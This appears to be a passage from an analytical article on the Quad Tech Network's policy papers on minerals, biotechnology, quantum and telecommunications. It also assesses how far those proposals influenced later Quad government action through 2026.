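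Some other 2023 papers proposed smaller steps. In *The Quad's role in shifting to resilient technology supply chains and energy security*, Curtis recommended loan guarantees, joint investment in mining projects, and research into batteries that need less cobalt and nickel. Joint investment would avoid part of Wilson's problem, since all the investors would share the returns. The ANU National Security College describes Raji Rajagopalan's paper as arguing for a common approach to critical technology supply chains, and Akira Igata's as arguing for more resilient ones. On energy, Noriko Endo wanted the four countries to align their decarbonisation policies, and Mannat Jaspal wanted to widen the "Quad Plus" framework, which brings in other countries. China still dominated important choke points in 2026, when the United States Studies Centre's *Operationalising the Quad Critical Minerals Initiative*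 examined the Quad's later minerals programme.

### Biotechnology: from shared rules to shared factories

Biotechnology shows most fully how a proposal developed, because Dirk van der Kley wrote about it in both phases. Modern biotechnology alters living things to make useful products, for example by altering yeast to produce milk. In September 2021 the Quad's leaders named it the first field whose trends they would monitor. Van der Kley responded two months later in *Shaping the Quad's DNA* (2021) with proposals mostly about rules and access. The four countries would align technical standards, discuss security and ethics, share expensive laboratories and gene banks, and explore how to help poorer countries develop their own biotechnology industries.

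Van der Kley also expected that American plans to bring drug manufacturing home would compete directly with India's ambition to become a global manufacturing hub. He thought that common manufacturing standards would help, but that governments could often do little about competing industrial policies.

By 2023 the emphasis had moved to money and factories. Van der Kley and Pavlich argued that editing genes was no longer the main obstacle for a new company, because CRISPR, a set of tools that cut DNA at chosen points, had made it routine to alter yeast or bacteria. The company still had to grow the altered organism in bulk. Laboratory tanks often hold tens of litres, a demonstration plant typically needs more than 500, and large facilities have over 500,000 litres of capacity. Few such plants were available. Australian start-ups told van der Kley and Pavlich that they had waited years for access,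 and high failure rates at this stage put investors off building more.

China had made large-scale biomanufacturing a central theme of its 2022 plan for the sector. Van der Kley and Pavlich feared that China would dominate this industry, as it had others, and gain leverage over supplies of medicine, food and fuel.

The main proposal was a joint construction fund that would use loan guarantees, early grants and tax breaks to help build demonstration and large-scale facilities. It would also support "molecular farms", which grow the products in plants instead of tanks. The fund was intended to reach billions of dollars eventually. The first American contribution could come from US$1.2 billion that the Department of Defense had announced for biomanufacturing, and Australia could use its National Reconstruction Fund.

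But the American money was meant to build up industry in the United States, and the paper does not set out how to decide what each country would contribute or where the plants would go. Van der Kley and Pavlich recognised that American programmes might compete with those of partner countries. They hoped each country would do what it does best, with India producing cheaply at scale and Japan contributing its long experience of fermentation. Wilson's account of minerals suggests that complementary strengths are not enough when every government wants the factories in its own country.

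#### The evidence behind the figures

The largest numbers in the strategy come from consultancies and an interest group:

| Source | Figure | What to bear in mind |
|---|---|---|
| McKinsey | Up to 60 per cent of inputs to the global economy could eventually come from biological processes | A theoretical ceiling; about a third of those inputs, such as wood and livestock, are biological already |
| Boston Consulting Group | Industries worth just under US$30 trillion could use biological manufacturing extensively by 2030 | The value of whole industries, not of the biological products |
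| Boston Consulting Group | More than 90 per cent of synthetic biology technologies fail because companies cannot scale them up | A consultancy's estimate, and central to the case for the fund |
| Good Food Institute | Alternative proteins alone will need 1,000 times more manufacturing capacity by 2030 | The institute promotes alternative proteins |

The body of Van der Kley's 2021 paper includes the qualification about wood and livestock, but the 2023 strategy gives the 60 per cent figure without it. With that qualification, about 40 per cent of inputs are left for biology to replace. The interviews are better evidence that a shortage existed, but they cannot show how much capacity the Quad should build.

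#### Research, visas and early projects

A second fund would support genetic engineering research by teams from different Quad countries. Researchers in Japan and India had told van der Kley and Pavlich that existing grants ended before their work was ready for companies to develop. The fund would cover gene therapies, rapid genetic screening and the use of AI to design proteins.

A research collaboration office would address more ordinary obstacles by paying for equipment and training, subsidising travel and seeking faster visas. Conference invitations were usually sent eight to ten weeks ahead, but an Indian researcher waited an average of 63 days just for an interview at an American mission. The office could coordinate applications, but the US government would still decide how quickly to issue visas. Indian researchers also worried about losing talent abroad, so van der Kley and Pavlich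 proposed a permanent training and research hub in India.

They suggested three early projects to build momentum. The first was a biopesticide from the University of Queensland and an Indian seed company. The second was a plant in Queensland where an American company makes fuel from sugarcane waste. The third was disease surveillance, in which India and the United States already cooperated. Starting with existing work is sensible, but none involved all four countries, and two would need new Quad money to expand, so they could do little to show that the money was justified before governments had agreed to provide it.

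#### AI and genetic data

AI matters to the strategy partly because it can design proteins. Manufacturers use proteins called enzymes to speed up chemical reactions, and scientists used to look for suitable ones in nature. Van der Kley and Pavlich reported that AI could now design new enzymes, which were quicker to obtain and often worked better. They compared this with a COVID-19 vaccine from the University of Washington, the first medicine to contain a protein designed by people, and wrote that AI could develop similar proteins in seconds. They expected this to speed up manufacturing, although manufacturers still need large tanks even with better enzymes.

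AI can also search genetic records for combinations of genes that raise the risk of a disease, so that doctors know which tests a patient needs. The records are sensitive because someone might identify a person from them even after the names are removed. Chinese genomics companies had stored data from abroad in China's National GeneBank. In 2021 van der Kley doubted that the Quad countries would ever manage such data on the same principles. The 2023 strategy proposed a unit to look for common ground on ethics but no rules for pooling genetic data, so it did not resolve that doubt.

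### Quantum computing and the scientific workforce

Quantum computers use the behaviour of very small particles to do certain calculations much faster than ordinary machines. A large enough one could break much of the encryption that protects communications today. The ANU National Security College published four short papers on the subject in December 2023. Sam Howell wrote about the race to build these machines and how the Quad could cooperate in it. Takahiro Tsuchiya proposed a Quad Quantum Network Initiative and wanted the four countries to prioritise quantum computing and a quantum internet, which would link quantum devices. Jennifer Jackett, who had co-edited the Phase Two series, wrote about how to keep systems secure once current encryption is no longer safe. Prachi Mishra covered the shortage of skilled people in universities, companies and government.

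Four governments can probably work together more easily on Jackett's subject, replacing vulnerable encryption, than on building quantum computers. They can exchange advice on encryption without deciding whose companies should build the computers. A joint effort to build them would raise the same questions about industry as batteries and biomanufacturing do.

Three more papers dealt with the workforce in science, technology, engineering and mathematics (STEM). Luke Koslosky wrote on how the Quad countries could expand it, and Miah Hammond-Errey wrote on training and research relationships between them. In *STEM researchers from countries of concern*, Katsuya Tamai discussed why the Quad needs to stay open to foreign researchers. Countries of concern are states that a government regards as a security risk. Laboratories that admit their scientists might pass sensitive work to a rival government,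 but they lose skilled people if they turn them away.

According to publication data that van der Kley and Pavlich collected, researchers in Australia, Japan and India each published more work in biochemistry, genetics and molecular biology with colleagues in China than with colleagues in either of the other two countries. China's share of this joint work was rising, while the United States' share was falling. A broad ban on Chinese partners would therefore end many working relationships, and the Quad would have few existing ones to replace them. The data do not show which projects were sensitive, so they do not help decide where a narrower restriction should apply. If researchers could move more easily within the Quad, India could also lose researchers to the United States.

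The college lists AI among the subjects of Hammond-Errey's and Tamai's papers but says both are about STEM workers in general, with no separate scheme for AI specialists.

### List of Phase Two and Phase Three papers

| Phase | Author | Subject | Main proposal or argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two | Wilson | Batteries | A Quad battery partnership |
| Two | Kuehn and Ray | 5G security | Common risk framework and a 5G Resilience Alliance |
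| Two | Curtis and Rasser | 5G and undersea cables | Open RAN, joint finance and cable monitoring |
| Two | van der Kley | Biotechnology | Shared standards, ethics talks and research facilities |
| Three | van der Kley and Pavlich | Biotechnology | Construction and research funds; collaboration office |
| Three | Manantan | Undersea cables | ASEAN-Quad working group and investment forum |
| Three | Patil | Telecommunications | Quad cooperation to secure Indo-Pacific networks |
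| Three | Watson and Chan Mow | Pacific telecommunications | Funding through local ministries |
| Three | Wilson | Critical minerals | An agreed division of labour |
| Three | Curtis | Supply chains and energy | Loan guarantees and joint investment |
| Three | Rajagopalan | Supply chains | A common Quad approach |
| Three | Igata | Supply chains | Greater resilience, balanced with innovation |
| Three | Endo | Green energy | Aligned decarbonisation policies |
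| Three | Jaspal | Energy | A wider Quad Plus framework |
| Three | Daisuke Kawai | Digital trade | New opportunities for the Quad to set rules |
| Three | Howell | Quantum computing | Closer cooperation |
| Three | Tsuchiya | Quantum networks | A Quad Quantum Network Initiative |
| Three | Jackett | Encryption | Cyber resilience in a post-quantum world |
| Three | Mishra | Quantum workforce | Closing the talent gap |
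| Three | Koslosky | STEM workforce | Cooperation on workforce growth |
| Three | Hammond-Errey | STEM workforce | A shared training pipeline and research ties |
| Three | Tamai | Foreign researchers | Continued openness |

The ANU National Security College identifies all the Phase Three papers as part of the network, either in its project list or, for the papers by Jackett and Mishra, in the label on each paper's entry. Three of the four Phase Two papers carry the series name on their title pages. For the fourth, Wilson's battery paper, the evidence is a library record that lists it in the series and names the college as copyright holder, and a Policy Forum notice of the college's event about the paper.

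## The 2023 dialogue and what reached governments

Most of the network's proposals needed public money or a change in the rules, so they could have little effect unless officials took them up. The simplest way to reach officials was to publish the papers online, where anyone could download them. It also helped that the United States Studies Centre ran an opinion piece just before the Quad's leaders met in September 2021, recommending the network's new papers on batteries, telecommunications and biotechnology as an action plan.

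The college also used its podcast and public events. In one episode of The National Security Podcast, Raji Rajagopalan and Akira Igata, who both wrote Phase Three papers on supply chains, discussed the Quad's technology work with John Hemmings of Pacific Forum. The episode notes linked to the network and its biotechnology strategy.

Two other routes were more direct. One was the private video calls that DFAT planned for Phase One, although there is no public record of their content. The other was the Working Group, whose objectives the network supported in Phase Three. The Department of Home Affairs both funded the network and led for Australia in the Working Group, so its officials could raise a proposal directly with the other three governments.

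### The Canberra dialogue

The Track 1.5 dialogue took place in Canberra on 11 and 12 September 2023. Most of the public information about it comes from the Department of Home Affairs' *Quad Tech Network Dialogue* (2023), a transcript of the first evening's reception dinner. Medcalf, the head of the college, welcomed senior officials from many Australian agencies, along with academics, think tank researchers and people from industry. The guests also included heads of diplomatic missions, some from countries outside the Quad, and politicians from both sides of the Australian parliament. Some guests may have come only for the dinner, so the transcript does not show which officials heard the researchers' proposals.

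Medcalf counted at least 22 papers, and only the biotechnology strategy was already public. At least 17 others later appeared under the network's name, which leaves up to four unaccounted for. He described the sessions as a "ruthless process of testing those ideas". The researchers may have revised their papers afterwards, but the earlier drafts are not public.

The keynote speaker was Clare O'Neil, then Australia's Minister for Home Affairs and Cyber Security. She was close to finishing a national cyber security strategy, which she had announced after serious attacks on the Australian companies Optus, Medibank and Latitude. She contrasted unsafe child car seats, which Australia would not let shops sell, with internet-connected baby monitors, which often have poor security. She wanted products to be "secure by design", meaning manufacturers build in protection from the start, and to carry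 a label so shoppers could check their security.

O'Neil saw the Quad as a way to put pressure on manufacturers. By her figure, the four countries make up 40 per cent of the world's economy, so common standards for devices and software could change what companies make everywhere. She asked the participants to work on this the next day, so the dialogue also gave a minister a chance to influence what the researchers discussed. It is not known whether they did. Neither the Quad foreign ministers' statement of May 2026 nor the leaders' press release of November 2026 includes common security standards for consumer devices.

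O'Neil also called the college "very influential" on the government's thinking. She gave no example, and a minister would be expected to praise her hosts at a dinner. There is no public participant list, agenda or summary of the sessions, and no account of how officials responded to particular papers.

### The forums in San Diego and Tokyo

The Canberra dialogue was separate from the Quad Critical and Emerging Technology Forum (Jackett 2024, *Delivering the Quad's tech agenda*), although the Australian National University was one of the forum's six sponsors. The Near East South Asia (NESA) Center for Strategic Studies, part of the US National Defense University, first held the forum in San Diego on 16–18 August 2023.

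The organisers published an agenda and a long summary, the NESA Center's *Quad Critical & Emerging Technology Forum* (2023). The 31 participants came from companies, laboratories, universities and government departments in all four countries. They criticised how the Quad explains its work. Most public information came from joint statements after senior meetings, and it was hard to learn how well a particular scheme was doing. For example, participants repeatedly asked about the status of the Quad Investors Network, a non-governmental body launched that spring to encourage private investment in technology.

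A working group on information sharing was harsher, complaining that Quad forums often met, reached some agreement, issued a press release and then began preparing for the next meeting. "Implementation is opaque, and potentially nonexistent," it concluded. These were discussion notes rather than study findings, but they came from people who followed the subject closely. If they could not tell what the governments had done about their own announcements, outsiders have little chance of tracing what the governments did with a research paper.

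The San Diego summary also contains the clearest evidence that the network's papers reached a meeting with officials from the four countries. Its reference list includes *Networked*, Curtis and Rasser's telecommunications paper, and the network's web page. One working group supported a digital infrastructure fund, an idea Rasser had proposed in 2021, although the summary does not give the group's source.

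The second forum took place in Tokyo on 19–21 August 2024. The NESA Center sponsored it, with support from the college, the University of Tokyo and the Observer Research Foundation, according to the college's *NSC experts advance Quad tech collaboration in Tokyo*. Jackett, van der Kley and Captain Sean Andrews from the college, along with its expert associate Huong Le Thu, joined discussions on technology investment, digital public infrastructure and maritime information sharing. The college presented this work as building on the Quad Tech Network, but did not call the forum a network event.

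### Comparing proposals with later government action

One test of influence is to compare the date of a proposal with the date of any similar action by the Quad governments.

| Proposal | Network paper | Quad government action | Match | Did the action follow the paper? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open RAN | Curtis and Rasser, 2021 | Memorandum in 2022; Palau project from 2023 | Yes | Yes |
| Joint finance and monitoring for undersea cables | Curtis and Rasser, 2021 | Cable partnership, 2023 | Partial | Yes, but joint finance had begun by 2020 |
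| ASEAN-Quad cable working group | Manantan, late 2023 | None in the 2026 statements | Absent | Not applicable |
| Critical minerals | Wilson, 2021 and 2023 | Critical Minerals Framework, 2026 | Partial | Yes |
| Biotechnology | van der Kley, 2021; van der Kley and Pavlich, 2023 | Monitoring from 2021; talks considered by mid-2023; biomanufacturing pledge in 2026 | Partial | Only the 2026 pledge followed both papers |
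| Shared AI computing for researchers | Rasser, 2021 | None; other AI programmes followed | Absent | Not applicable |

#### Open RAN

Open RAN is the closest match. The Quad governments signed a memorandum on it in 2022, and in 2023 their leaders announced a network in Palau, the first of its kind in the Pacific, according to the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet. The governments also published a report finding that operators could make Open RAN as secure as traditional networks. Curtis and Rasser had gone further, expecting it to be safer.

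Progress in Palau was slow. The project selected its suppliers only in February 2026, according to the Australian Foreign Minister's *Factsheet* (2026). *Quad unveils AI, minerals and maritime plans (Ld)* (Jha, 2026) reported that the foreign ministers planned that October to identify priority countries for further work on 5G, 6G and Open RAN.

The dates are consistent with influence, but officials could have learned about Open RAN elsewhere. Rakuten was already building its network in Japan when Curtis and Rasser wrote their paper. CNAS also published the paper separately in Washington, so an American official who had read it may not have come across the Quad Tech Network.

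#### Undersea cables

Curtis and Rasser's paper was out by late September 2021. In May 2023 the Quad's leaders announced the Quad Partnership for Cable Connectivity and Resilience, which shared the paper's main aim of helping the region build cables from trusted suppliers.

But the paper took the 2020 Palau cable as its model, and Australia, Japan and the United States were already doing what it proposed. They went on to fund the $135 million East Micronesia Cable, which Jackett notes was not officially a Quad activity.

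The paper's more specific proposals, for monitoring Chinese survey ships and strengthening international law on cables, are a better test. In May 2026 the foreign ministers announced joint maritime surveillance, starting in the Indian Ocean, but they described it as a general effort to track vessels and did not link it to cables. They also called for closer coordination against cable sabotage but did not propose new law.

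Manantan's paper on Southeast Asia was written for the September 2023 dialogue and published late that year, so it cannot have prompted the partnership and could only have affected its later work. By March 2024, Australia had set up a centre to give technical help with cables, particularly in Southeast Asia. Manantan wanted this kind of practical help, but the centre appeared so soon after the paper that planning for it probably began earlier.

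In July 2025 the partnership brought governments and industry together in New Delhi for the Wavelength Forum, which partly resembles the investment forum Manantan had proposed. Neither the ministers' May 2026 statement nor the Prime Minister of Australia's *Quad Leaders' Summit Joint Press Release* (2026) mentions the proposed ASEAN-Quad working group. The leaders instead welcomed Australia's plan to extend its part of the partnership to electricity cables, which neither network paper had recommended.

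#### Critical minerals

The Critical Minerals Framework of May 2026 is meant to guide the four governments in coordinating investment in mining, processing and recycling. This is close to Wilson's general aim and to Curtis's call for joint investment. However, the ministers' description does not include Wilson's central bargain over which country would do what, and the framework came almost five years after Wilson's battery paper. The ministers' reasons for acting included export restrictions and price manipulation, which would have worried them even without the network.

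#### Biotechnology

In this case the governments also influenced the network. The Quad's leaders had already chosen to monitor biotechnology when van der Kley's first paper came out. He had probably begun it before their decision, because the opinion piece published just before their September 2021 meeting listed biotechnology among the network's new reports. By mid-2023 the Quad was considering official and Track 1.5 talks on synthetic biology, the design and alteration of living things for practical uses. The college released its longer strategy that September and called it a horizon-scanning paper, a term the Quad also used for its own monitoring.

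In May 2026 the foreign ministers promised to work more closely on biomanufacturing to secure supplies of important medicines, but they did not announce van der Kley and Pavlich's joint construction fund.

#### Shared AI computing

The Quad governments have not announced anything like Rasser's research cloud. Their AI-ENGAGE programme has awarded over $6 million to six international research projects that use AI and other technologies in farming, but it does not create a shared computing service.

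The larger programme is the Super Intelligence Accelerator, which the foreign ministers announced in Atlanta in October 2026. According to a footnote, "super intelligence" means artificial intelligence in Australia, India and Japan. The ministers planned to provide more than $85 million to help countries across the Indo-Pacific access trusted technology, but did not say how much each government would pay. The leaders endorsed the accelerator in Manila on 17 November.

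President Trump described it differently three days later. According to IANS's *Trump puts limits on Quad AI plan* (2026), he said that the four countries would develop superintelligence together, but with limited American participation, and that he wanted the technology developed in the United States. He did not explain what research the United States would share, and a common research cloud would be hard to build on those terms.

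### Why a match does not prove influence

None of the official Quad documents used in this comparison cites the network. The documents are the Australian government's 2023 summary of the Quad's technology work, the ministers' statement and factsheet of May 2026, and the leaders' press release of November 2026. In her speech, O'Neil called the network "enormously valuable and important", but she did not name a proposal that the government had adopted. The lack of citations is only weak evidence against influence, because diplomatic statements rarely credit research papers.

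Agreement between the papers and government policy is also weak evidence of influence, because some agreement was likely even if no official read the papers. Researchers and officials read the same news about Huawei, Chinese export controls and damaged cables. Several of the researchers had worked in government, and in Phase Three the college matched the network's objectives to the Working Group's.

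Unusual proposals are a better test of the network's influence, because officials are less likely to have thought of them independently. The research cloud, the ASEAN-Quad cable group and the biotechnology construction fund do not appear in the official statements of 2026. The proposals that governments did adopt, such as supporting Open RAN and paying for cables, were already common in policy circles. This suggests that the network had little direct effect on Quad programmes. It may have had smaller effects, such as a briefing that helped an official defend an existing plan, but only internal documents or the officials' own accounts could show that.

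### The network and the Quad in December 2026

The last dated papers in the network's series appeared on the college's website on 13 December 2023. The Canberra dialogue is the last known event held under the network's name. In May 2026 the college still had a page describing only three phases of the network. There is no public record of a fourth round of funding, and no known announcement that the network has closed. The college has continued to work on technology, and in 2026 it published a report on Australia's submarine cables, but it did not label the report as part of the network.

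The Quad went through a period of doubt. When the foreign ministers met in New Delhi on 26 May 2026, nearly two years had passed since the last leaders' summit, and the summit India was due to host in 2025 had not taken place, according to The Wire. The leaders met in Manila that November.

The Australian Foreign Minister's *Quad Foreign Ministers' Meeting Joint Statement* (2026) still lists technology as one of the Quad's four main areas of work. The ministers called AI "a transformative force for our long-term prosperity" and emphasised the supply chains behind it. They welcomed Pax Silica, an American-led initiative to secure those supply chains, and supported cooperation in areas including minerals, semiconductors, computing power and trusted networks. They did not propose common rules for how governments or companies should use AI, the subject that Rasser, and Ford and Clifford, had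 addressed in 2021.

The ministers also favoured open network designs that reduce dependence on a single supplier. For the following months, they planned work on communications standards, a workshop on digital identity and a Track 1.5 meeting on training people to develop technical standards. They did not say who would run that meeting.
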